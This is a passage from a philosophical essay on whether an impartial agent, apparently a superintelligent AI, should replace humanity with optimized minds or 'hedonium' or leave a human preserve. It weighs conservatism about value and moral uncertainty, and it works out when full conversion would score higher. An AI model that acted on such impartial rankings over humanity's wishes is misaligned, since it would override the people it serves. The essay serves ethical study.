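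The last column shows a problem that Bader raises. If the agent wrongly creates the modest successors, they gain the extra 5. The agent should then keep them instead of creating the great ones, so it has nothing to correct even though it made a mistake. It should even be glad it made the mistake, because the modest successors are now worth 19, more than the 15 that humans were worth while they existed.

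Bader concludes that assigning extra value to existing things is the wrong way to explain why we shouldn't replace them. He finds it more promising to say that they have a status we must respect. This avoids the problem in the table, but it turns conservatism into a limit on what an agent may do, like the ban on killing. The agent could then agree that a world with great successors is better and still be forbidden to replace us.

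Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, suggests that acting rightly may itself make an outcome better. If so, when we ought to preserve something, the outcome in which we preserve it is better in that respect. This could settle close cases, but it is hard to believe that one agent's right action would be worth as much as billions of galaxies of happy minds.

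### Whether this is status quo bias

In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with a sweeter version that had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers were furious, and the company brought the old one back. Nebel uses this case to illustrate status quo bias, which experiments have found in choices about investments, health plans and electricity supply. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post, argues that Cohen's principle merely turns this irrational tendency into a theory.

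Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for detecting status quo bias. If someone opposes a technology that would make people more intelligent, the test is to consider whether she would also oppose making people *less* intelligent. If she would, she must think that the present level is about right. That would be quite a coincidence, so she needs to explain her position. She might point to the difficulty of switching or to uncertainty about the results. If she has no explanation, we should suspect bias.

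Nebel points out that Cohen's principle supplies an explanation. Changing human intelligence in either direction might damage existing ways of life, and if those are valuable, we have some reason to keep them. The reason may be too weak to justify rejecting the technology, but it isn't arbitrary. The principle also doesn't support every preference for the status quo. Imagine that a genie offers to make everyone in Britain drive on the right, with new road signs, new habits and no accidents. Few people would think it important to stay on the left, because driving on the left isn't valuable in itself. (Nebel suspects that the same is true of the original Coke.)

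This is a good reply to the charge that conservatism is *only* bias, but it doesn't show that the principle is true. Someone could still suspect that we find the principle attractive because we are biased. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) tries to avoid this issue by arguing that some things have properties that directly warrant conserving them. To apply that argument to conversion, we would need to know whether humanity has such properties.

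In a more revealing reversal, designed minds settled the Earth long ago. They are much happier than humans would be, and have their own friendships and music. Humans exist only as a blueprint, and an agent could gradually phase out the designed minds to make room for us. If you think it should leave them alone, as Cohen's principle suggests, then your objection to replacement protects whoever is already there rather than humans in particular. If you want the agent to build humans anyway, status quo bias can't be the reason, but you need to explain why a less happy human world would be better, and you may simply be partial to your own kind.

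One can ask the same about a world that already consists of hedonium. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), Nebel argues that nobody has reason to hold on to a pleasant sensation if a more pleasant one could replace it, even though pleasure is good in itself. If he is right, the bliss in hedonium doesn't need to be preserved. He therefore replaces Cohen's principle with the principle that we have reason to preserve things that are worth caring about for their own sake, when and because this is good for them. Pleasure isn't such a thing, but the minds that feel it may be. If they are, an agent would have as much reason not to kill blissful minds and replace them with new humans as it has not to kill humans and replace them with new blissful minds. This seems fair, but it makes a great deal depend on which minds existed first.

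Nebel raises a related problem about undoing changes. Suppose that All Souls, the Oxford research college Cohen loved, admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. A conservative should surely want to reverse all this the next day if someone could. Yet Cohen's principle gives a reason to preserve the college as it now is, if it still has some value, and no reason to bring back the old one. Likewise, the principle would give an agent that had just converted the Earth into happy minds no reason to restore humanity.

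Cohen's principle gives a bad status quo less protection, because he wants to keep only what is valuable. But most things people want to keep are partly good and partly bad. If slaves built a beautiful city, the principle may protect the buildings, though not the slavery.

Bader asks whether a conservative who thinks existing good things deserve extra loyalty should also think existing bad things deserve extra hostility. Suppose this hostility makes any existing bad thing count as 5 worse than it is. A situation worth −10 then counts as −15, so moving to one worth −12 looks like an improvement. Once the new situation exists, it counts as −17, so moving to −14 looks like an improvement too. An agent could make things worse forever while thinking every step was progress. To avoid this, a conservative has to explain why the bias applies only to good things.

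### Relationships

In the Book of Job, God allows Satan to kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Nebel uses the story to show how strange replacement can seem. Even if the new children are just as lovable, Job has reason to wish that the first ten had lived, because he loves those particular children and not merely as examples of lovable children.

Job's reason is partly a father's reason, so it doesn't settle what an impartial agent should think. On a view that Nebel attributes to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, reasons for preserving things depend on the attitudes of the people who value them. Valuing something involves attachment, and we can become attached only to things we are acquainted with. This explains why Job can't be attached to future children as he is to those he has. But it also means that an agent with no attachment to anyone's children has no reason of this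 kind to preserve them.

Nebel objects that he has reason to prevent the destruction of things he doesn't value himself, such as opera and other people's children. That reason might come from the harm to people who do value them. But Nebel thinks an outsider who could easily save an old friendship should do so even if one of the friends would get over the loss and form a new friendship that left her very slightly better off overall. He is inclined to say that a friendship can itself fare well or badly, and that ending it is bad for the friendship.

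If that is right, friendships matter from an impartial standpoint. But then an impartial agent should be willing to break up one marriage if this is the only way to save two others that are just as good. Many people would find this outrageous, and the couple in the first marriage would have no reason to welcome it. This suggests that much of what makes their marriage irreplaceable exists only from their own point of view.

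Whichever view is correct, existing relationships mainly give an agent reason to delay the conversion. It can let friends grow old together and convert their planet after they have died. If it can extend their lives, it also has reason to do so. Only ties that outlast a single lifetime, such as a grandmother's concern for her family line, count against ending humanity slowly.

### Cultures and traditions

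Cultures outlive their members, so the value of a culture could give an agent a reason to keep something human going for thousands of years. Part of that value seems to lie in the culture's history. Even a perfect replica of Venice would lack the city's history, so one might conclude that nothing could replace the original.

The philosopher Erich Hatala Matthes argues that old objects have historical value because they connect us to the past, and that they can have this value even when a suitable replacement exists. Nebel's example of Princess Diana's dress supports him. Suppose you treasure a dress because she wore it, but you lose it while acquiring another that she wore and that matters just as much to you. It isn't obvious that you have much to regret.

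History can also fit into the kind of theory that Cohen opposed. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, shows that a consequentialist can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as valuable in itself. The agent needs no special bias to keep Venice, because a new city would have less history. *Conservatism Reconsidered* argues that a case it calls Mirrored Histories still favours Cohen's thesis over many of its rivals, at least for people who share his attitude. If history is just another good, it counts against conversion from an impartial standpoint, but a sufficiently happy or accomplished civilization can outweigh it. New civilizations will also eventually have long histories of their own.

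Another suggestion is that human cultures are precious because they are unique. The philosopher Gwen Bradford has pointed out that this idea is in tension with the thought that we have reason to promote what is good. If being unique made a violin better, the owner of two identical violins would have some reason to burn one of them. Uniqueness, like variety, is also easy for a designer to produce. Perhaps uniqueness matters only because it explains why we can't make up for a loss. When the last speaker of a language dies, nobody can recover the jokes that worked only in that language, and inventing a new language doesn't make up for losing the old one.

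Any defence of existing cultures has to allow for change, because a culture that never changed would be very unlike the ones we have. Latin turned into Spanish and Italian without anyone deciding to destroy it, and few Italians regret the change. Cohen's view seems flexible enough to allow for this. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) conclude that his view gives no sweeping objection to human enhancement and may even support enhancements that preserve our valuable features, though it could restrict how people pursue them. John Danaher goes further in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, arguing that people may need enhancement to maintain the values they now live by.

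Culture could also pass gradually from humans to artificial successors. Suppose artificial children grow up among human musicians, learn the blues from them and teach it to their own students. They would belong to the tradition as much as any human pupil does, unlike simulated musicians who only seem to remember the Mississippi Delta. If what matters is that traditions continue, Shiller's peaceful replacement could preserve many of them. Valuing culture gives us a strong reason to reject a universe of bliss without any culture, but a much weaker reason to reject successors who inherit ours.

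### Humanity itself

Scheffler asks people to imagine that they will live out their natural lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In another version, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but everyone has become infertile. He thinks many people would lose interest in much of what they now care about. Searching for a cure for cancer would seem less worthwhile if it might take fifty years, and even writing novels or enjoying music might seem pointless. If so, much of the value of our lives depends on strangers who will live after we die.

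This counts against Shiller's claim that we would lose comparatively little by going extinct. An agent that cared about the living would have to take their despair into account. But the living may not need their successors to be human. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial beings could provide the continuing lives that give ours meaning. A researcher might be content to leave an unfinished proof to an artificial student, though it is harder to imagine one leaving the search for a cancer cure to beings who don't get cancer.

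Scheffler's thought experiment is evidence about what living people value. If humans no longer cared whether others came after them, perhaps because an agent had made them so happy that they rarely thought about it, this reason for continuing humanity would lose most of its force. An agent that doesn't value humanity has this reason only if it cares about people who do.

Frick's account of procreation holds that we have no reason to create people just because they would be happy. This seemed to leave an impartial agent with no reason to want the living to have descendants. In a 2017 essay on the survival of humanity, Frick fills this gap without appealing to anybody's feelings. He argues that humanity has value in itself, and that the right response to this value includes wanting humanity to survive. He compares valuing humanity to valuing a species or a work of art. We want blue whales to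 survive without thinking there should be as many of them as possible.

If this is correct, the value of humanity is agent-neutral and affects which world is best. But whether it counts against replacing humanity depends on what makes humanity valuable. Frick mentions our use of language, our capacity for reasoning and morality, and our ability to create and appreciate art. A designed mind could have all of these. If these are what matters, designed minds could preserve what is valuable about humanity, and an agent would need a further reason, such as Cohen's bias, to prefer the beings who already have them.

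Nebel's principle could provide that reason if humanity, like a friendship, can fare well or badly. Extinction would then be bad for humanity. Creating successors wouldn't make up for this, because coming into existence can't be better for them than never existing. This last step relies on a form of neutrality about new beings, which has its own problems. It is less clear that lasting forever would be good for humanity. Nebel thinks a chalk drawing on a pavement is no worse for fading if its artist meant it to fade, and that a conversation may have a natural end. Nobody intended a particular lifespan for humanity, so it is hard to say when its end would come too soon.

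*Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) considers a more modest defence, that we should resist radical departures from human nature because it is *our* nature, whether or not it has any value in itself. Common-sense morality lets people favour their families and friends, and perhaps it lets them be partial to humanity in the same way. *Bioconservatism, partiality, and the human nature objection to enhancement* argues that Cohen's view needs such partiality to support a more plausible objection to enhancement. The philosopher Robert Adams similarly suggested in 1979 that we may legitimately prefer the continuation of humanity to its replacement by a more excellent species.

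Shiller would reply that attachment to one's own group also lies behind racism and sexism. But partiality isn't always objectionable. A mother can read to her own son every night without wronging the children next door, though she may not take their food. Similarly, humans who favoured humanity could reasonably decline to replace themselves, but it would be harder to justify stopping other beings from using galaxies that no human needs. Human partiality also gives an impartial AI no reason to rank a human world above the alternatives, although it gives humans a good reason not to build an AI that would act on its impartial ranking.

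On Frick's view, even an impartial agent should preserve humanity, but only if humanity's survival is valuable enough. As with blue whales, this value doesn't grow in proportion to the population, so a few thousand people might be enough to preserve most of it. Humanity's survival would then have to outweigh only the hedonium that the agent could make from the resources those people use, rather than a whole universe of hedonium.

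## When a world that keeps humans would be the best one

An agent can convert almost all of the universe into hedonium and leave a preserve where humans and other life from Earth carry on. This appeals to many people who think the happiness of new minds matters but don't want to die for it. Whether such a world could be the best one, or only an attractive second best, depends on how much happiness is lost by not converting the preserve and whether anything in it is worth that much.

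### The Milky Way preserve

Right after describing how an AI might kill everyone to make hedonium, Bostrom suggested that it could instead set aside the Milky Way as a preserve for us and convert the rest of the accessible universe. By his count, this would leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure and one for humans and other animals, who could build civilizations there that last for billions of years. The AI would achieve "a nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)" with much less harm to us. Moorhouse and MacAskill count only 20 billion reachable galaxies, which makes the Milky Way's share larger, but still only 0.000000005%.

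Sparing the Milky Way is wrong under hedonistic utilitarianism as Bostrom stated it, because converting the galaxy would produce more pleasure. Bostrom was inclined to prefer sparing it anyway. He inferred that someone with this preference doesn't put acting permissibly ahead of everything else, but he thought she could still place great weight on morality.

Häggström denies this. He imagines Bostrom doing the final bit of programming that decides between the two plans. Because the plans differ only in the Milky Way, he compares only what happens there. With the preserve, perhaps $10^{24}$ beings will thrive there for trillions of years, compared with perhaps $10^{45}$ even happier beings for about as long under full conversion. On these made-up but not absurd numbers, choosing the preserve would be far worse than every other immoral act in history. Häggström suspects that pointing to the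 fraction is like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He still shares Bostrom's preference, and admits that he might be swayed by the fraction if the decision were his. In his later paper on AI goals, he calls the preserve "an astonishing compromise" between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

The two disagree about whether the fraction lost or the absolute amount lost matters. Suppose astronomers discover that the agent can reach only the Milky Way. Keeping a preserve of the same size would then mean giving up all the hedonium the agent could have made, instead of one part in 20 billion. But the same minds would go uncreated in both cases, so on the total view the loss is equally bad. The fraction would matter if value had a ceiling and the other galaxies brought the total close to it, but Bostrom's argument assumes a theory with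 no ceiling.

When we judge people, the fraction they give seems to matter. If a woman with ten billion dollars gives away all but ten million, most of us would say she cares a great deal about others, even though the money she kept could have saved many lives. So Bostrom may be right that someone who sets aside one galaxy takes morality seriously. But that is a judgment about the person, and it doesn't affect Häggström's comparison of the two outcomes. If value is additive and only pleasure counts, the world with the preserve is worse because it lacks a galaxy's worth of bliss.

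### Doing well by two standards

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the universe: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. From a total utilitarian perspective, the third is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be more than 90% as desirable as giving humans everything, because advanced technology would make even a small share astronomically valuable.

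The remaining scores in the table are based on the assumptions that humans get 1/120 as much welfare from the same resources as super-beneficiaries do, as in the hypothetical energy example, and that a world without humans is worth nothing by the human standard.

| Who gets the resources | Total utilitarian standard | Ordinary human standard |
|---|---|---|
| Humans get everything | 0.8% | 100% |
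| Super-beneficiaries get everything | 100% | 0% |
| Super-beneficiaries 99.99%, humans 0.01% | 99.99% | 90% or more |

The mixed division looks excellent, but it isn't the best outcome under either standard. Anyone certain of the total utilitarian standard would see the human share as a waste of two million galaxies. Shulman and Bostrom say only that protecting humans could be defensible as a wise compromise, whether or not it is optimal in fundamental moral theory. They compare this to the common view that it is fine to support minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

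People with different values might also agree to such a division. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a trade in which one group turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and total utilitarians get the other galaxies. But an outcome everyone would accept may not be the best one.

### The Earth-Cosmos Binary

Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, come closer to claiming that a preserve would be best. They imagine a genie that can do anything the laws of physics allow but can't do its own moral reasoning, and ask what people should wish for. Their answer is to preserve Earth and some region around it for humans and other existing life, and to optimize the rest of the accessible cosmos for whatever has moral value. They leave open where the boundary should be and what the optimizers should produce. (The journal *Futures* published an article with the same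 title in 2026, and Baum, in *Publications*, a list on his website, describes it as a rough proposal.)

They also argue that both sides would give up very little. The Sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, so even a preserve as large as the Solar System would leave almost everything for optimization. Life from Earth has hardly used anything beyond the Solar System. People have sent five probes towards interstellar space and otherwise mostly looked at the stars. Losing access to other galaxies might restrict astronomy and future exploration, but it wouldn't affect most of what people do.

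This is an argument for a compromise, and it has the same weakness as Bostrom's, which is that a small loss is still a loss. Someone who thinks we should turn a desert into a forest if the forest is better can also say we should turn the Earth into something better. Baum and Owe accept that the logic is sound and say they can't definitively reject it.

Their other argument is that preserving Earth might make the world better overall. Perhaps preservation has some finite value, which an agent should weigh against the value of optimizing. This value may be especially high for Earth because of its living things. If preserving Earth is worth more than optimizing it, but optimizing is worth more everywhere else, then the best universe is one where Earth is preserved and the rest is optimized. Preserving Earth would then sacrifice no value overall, so a perfectly impartial agent would choose it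 even without a reason to compromise.

The argument doesn't work if preservation is valuable everywhere. Some environmental philosophers see value in leaving natural processes alone even on lifeless worlds, since such processes produced everything there is. If that value is high enough, the agent shouldn't convert anything. Baum and Owe doubt this, because they find it almost unthinkable that turning the Earth into another dead planet would be good. But this shows only that a living planet is worth more than a dead one, and someone could accept that and still think we should leave both as they are.

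### What would make a preserve optimal

Baum and Owe say what would have to be true for a preserve to be best, but they don't say how valuable preservation would need to be. That is easy to work out if value adds up. Suppose that a unit of resources is worth $k$ when the agent optimizes it and $h$ when humans use it, with $k$ greater than $h$. The agent has $R$ units and could leave $r$ of them to humans. Let $K$ be the value of keeping humanity, over and above the value of what goes on in human lives. The two worlds are then worth

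$$\text{full conversion: } kR \qquad\qquad \text{preserve: } k(R - r) + hr + K$$

and the preserve is better if

$$K > r(k - h)$$

The rest of the universe no longer affects the comparison, which is Häggström's point in another form. Even if 20 billion galaxies are optimized, leaving one alone is justified only if humanity is worth more than the optimized matter that would take our place.

Under hedonism, $K$ is zero, because only pleasure and suffering matter and $h$ already includes them. The condition then fails for a preserve of any size. The same is true of any theory on which a world's value is the sum of how well its lives go, whoever lives them. $K$ can be positive only if something has particular value, perhaps the people now alive, their cultures or humanity itself. This value must also be agent-neutral, or $K$ is zero for an impartial agent.

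At the hypothetical ratio of 120 to 1, the energy that sustains one person has $h = 1$ and $k = 120$. Leaving eight billion people just that energy would be justified only if keeping humanity mattered as much as the welfare of an extra 952 billion people over the same period. Some people will find that plausible, since they would not trade humanity's survival for any number of extra happy lives elsewhere. Others will think it shows how much we are asking of an impartial agent. If hedonium is a million times as efficient as human life, the 952 billion rises to about eight million billion.

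The human contribution $h$ could also be lower than one might expect. Both Bostrom's preserve and Baum and Owe's include animals. If most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy, a planet full of jungles might have a negative $h$, and keeping it would lose more value than the displaced hedonium would have contributed. An agent could reduce the loss by curing diseases and improving human and animal lives, though if it changed enough, it would no longer be preserving much.

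If the total has a low ceiling, $k$ should be the value that the last bit of hedonium adds, which could be close to zero once there are billions of galaxies of it. A very small $K$ would then be enough.

### How large the best preserve would be

The loss from a preserve grows with its size, but $K$ may not. If one planet is enough to sustain humanity and everything that makes it valuable, preserving a second planet loses another $r(k - h)$ and adds nothing to $K$. The best preserve is therefore the smallest one that secures $K$.

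The table compares four preserves. It measures resources by starlight, treats the Sun as an average star, and assumes the gap between optimized and human use is the same everywhere. The last column shows how large $K$ must be relative to the $K$ required for an Earth-sized preserve.

| Preserve | Share of reachable resources | $K$ required |
|---|---|---|
| Earth and the sunlight that falls on it | about $5 \times 10^{-32}$ | 1 |
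| The Solar System | about $10^{-22}$ | about 2 billion |
| The Milky Way | about $5 \times 10^{-11}$ | about $10^{21}$ |
| 0.01% of everything | $10^{-4}$ | about $2 \times 10^{27}$ |

Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so the agent could collect the rest without blocking ours. Earth's share by mass is larger, but still only about three millionths of the Sun's mass. So an argument strong enough to protect Earth may be far too weak to protect the Solar System, let alone the galaxy that Bostrom had in mind.

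$K$ might increase gradually with the size of the preserve instead of appearing all at once. The agent should then keep enlarging the preserve until the next unit of resources adds only $k - h$ to $K$. A thousand inhabited planets might allow a thousand new human cultures, each adding some value. But the extra planets would add little to the value of things that already exist, such as Venice, and the new cultures would have to be worth more than whatever else the agent could build in their place.

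There are better reasons to want more than a planet. The Sun will last only a few billion more years. If it matters that humanity survives for as long as possible, the preserve needs fuel for later or a way to move people to another star. It may also matter that people are free to explore. If they could never leave home because an agent had claimed everything beyond the atmosphere, humanity might seem more like an exhibit than a civilization, and perhaps much of what makes us worth keeping would be gone. It is hard to say how much space people need to be free, but few people today feel confined because they can't roam a galaxy.

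The smallest adequate preserve could also be much smaller than the Earth. If $K$ is the value of each person now alive, the preserve has to hold all eight billion of us, but only until we die. If $K$ is the value of humanity as a whole, an island might be enough, and the agent could convert everyone who doesn't live there. A preserve large enough for everyone *and* their descendants is justified only if $K$ includes both kinds of value, or if humanity would lose a lot of its value by shrinking.

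The condition isn't specific to humans, and any other inhabited planet would have to meet it too. Baum and Owe suggest that the agent might also preserve other inhabited planets it comes across, and they compare the result to Swiss cheese, with the preserved planets as the holes.

The test also applies to what the agent has made. Suppose it optimizes the nearest thousand stars and then discovers a better kind of mind. Those thousand stars now contain existing beings, who may have particular value just as we do. Baum and Owe suggest leaving them as they are and using the new design further out, so that the universe ends up as a series of rings around the Earth, each better than the last. An agent that foresaw this would do well to finish its research before building anything, because every early design it has reason to preserve takes up space permanently.

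### Whether humans and designed minds should live together

Baum and Owe also consider mixing humans and optimized beings in one place instead of keeping humans in a separate preserve. The optimized beings might enjoy our company, much as people enjoy pets or take an interest in historical specimens. Humans might get help with problems they can't solve themselves. Humans are less likely to be of any practical use to minds so superior to theirs.

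Baum and Owe are sceptical. They find it hard to see much value in preserving life from Earth without also preserving the Earth, and they think a planet full of optimized beings is no longer the Earth in any meaningful sense. They add that anyone who would enjoy having humans as pets might enjoy a wildlife reserve even more. They want to keep optimized beings and life from Earth mostly apart, though they allow for a somewhat blurry boundary.

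Whether they are right depends partly on what the optimized beings are like. Hedonium has no social desires, and people would gain nothing from living next to it. If the best minds are instead sociable super-achievers, they and humans could become friends, and the same planet might contribute to both $K$ and the optimized part of the total. Mixing the two groups is better if a shared region is worth more than the same resources split between two separate regions.

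However, $K$ might be lower in a shared region. A human composer would find it hard to keep working if her neighbours could write a better symphony in minutes. Small languages often disappear without anyone forbidding them, because children prefer a language that gives them access to more books and jobs. If humanity is valuable partly because our culture continues as something recognizably ours, that culture may need some distance to survive, though the two groups could still visit each other.

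### Unsure which theory is right

Everything so far assumes that the agent knows the value of $K$, but a sensible agent might be unsure. Perhaps it finds the total view more convincing than any view on which humanity has particular value, but isn't certain. It could then rank outcomes by their average value across the theories, weighting each theory by how likely it thinks that theory is to be true.

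Take the two standards in Shulman and Bostrom's example as rival moral theories, and their percentages as points. An agent that gives each theory a probability of 50% gets the following averages:

- Humans get everything: about 50
- Super-beneficiaries get everything: 50
- Super-beneficiaries 99.99%, humans 0.01%: about 95

The mixed world is best by a wide margin, although neither theory ranks it first. With these numbers, it remains best as long as the probability of the total view is between about 9% and 99.99%, so even an agent that was almost sure of the total view would keep some humans.

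But this treats a point on one theory as worth the same as a point on the other, and nothing in the theories justifies that. Suppose that more is at stake on the total view, so that each of its points counts for 9,100 of the other theory's. Giving humans 0.01% then loses slightly more value than it gains, and the agent should convert everything. Shulman and Bostrom observe more generally that, depending on how the agent handles its uncertainty, it might spend everything on super-beneficiaries even if it thinks this is unlikely to be the best use of resources, or set some aside for existing humans even if it thinks this is probably a mistake. They find the second result more plausible.

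Moorhouse and MacAskill examine several ways of putting theories on a common scale. They imagine someone who gives equal weight to three utilitarian views. Value has no limits on the first, both a ceiling and a floor on the second, and only a ceiling on the third. If the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is set equal for all three, a guaranteed common-sense utopia averages about 0.53 on their scale from 0 to 1. It scores only 0.0001 on the view without limits, but 0.8 on each of the others.

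They then use each method to compare two gambles. The cautious one has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of a near-best future. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. The method that fixes the gap between extinction and the best future strongly favours the cautious gamble, and rates the ambitious one far worse than extinction. Another method, which gives every theory the same spread of value across possible outcomes, narrowly favours the cautious gamble. A third matches theories at points where they seem to mean the same thing, such as the badness of a given amount of suffering, and rates the ambitious gamble as much better.

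Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the method that most strongly favours caution, which requires every theory to agree on how much better the best feasible future is than extinction. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, the unlimited view's weight in choices about things of a known size should then have fallen to less than a billionth of what it was. It seems absurd that learning about distant galaxies should make a theory count for less on Earth.

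This objection also applies to the averages of 50, 50 and 95, because they are percentages of the best possible outcome, and that scale depends on the size of the universe. Bostrom's appeal to fractions depends on it too. Measured as a percentage, giving up the Milky Way is almost no loss on the total view, and would be even less of one if the universe turned out to be bigger.

Suppose instead that converting one galaxy is worth 100 points on the total view, and that humans having everything is still worth 100 on the human standard. A preserve of 0.01% then loses about 200 million points on the total view and gains at most 100 on the human standard, so an agent evenly divided between the two should reject it. A preserve the size of the Milky Way loses about 99 points, and if the human standard gives it 90, the agent should narrowly reject that too. But a preserve the size of the Solar System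 loses less than a billionth of a point, so the agent should accept it if the human standard gives it any appreciable value.

A more exact version is possible if the theories agree about the value of welfare and differ only about whether keeping humanity has further value. If the agent thinks there is a probability $q$ that it does, the preserve has the higher expected value when

$$qK > r(k - h)$$

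If an agent gives this a 10% chance, $K$ must be ten times as large as it would need to be if the agent were certain. An Earth-sized preserve requires a $K$ about $10^{21}$ times smaller than a preserve the size of the Milky Way does, so the size of the preserve may matter much more than the agent's confidence.

Baum and Owe also mention that optimization might fail. An AI that misunderstood its instructions could fill the cosmos with smiley faces instead of happy minds, and a preserve on Earth would then serve as a backup that still held something of value. If value adds up, however, a 10% risk of failure only reduces the expected value of an optimized unit from 120 to 108, which is still far more than 1. The risk alone would justify a preserve only if it exceeded 99%. A backup makes more sense if value has a ceiling, but as Baum and Owe note, it is useless if the failure spreads across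 the boundary.

An agent that expects to learn more has a further reason to keep humans for now, because it can convert a preserve later but can't bring back people it has killed. By waiting a thousand years, it loses only what the converted preserve would have produced in that time, which for an Earth-sized preserve is very little compared with everything else the agent is doing. If it still can't tell by then whether humanity has a value of its own, it has the same reason to keep waiting.
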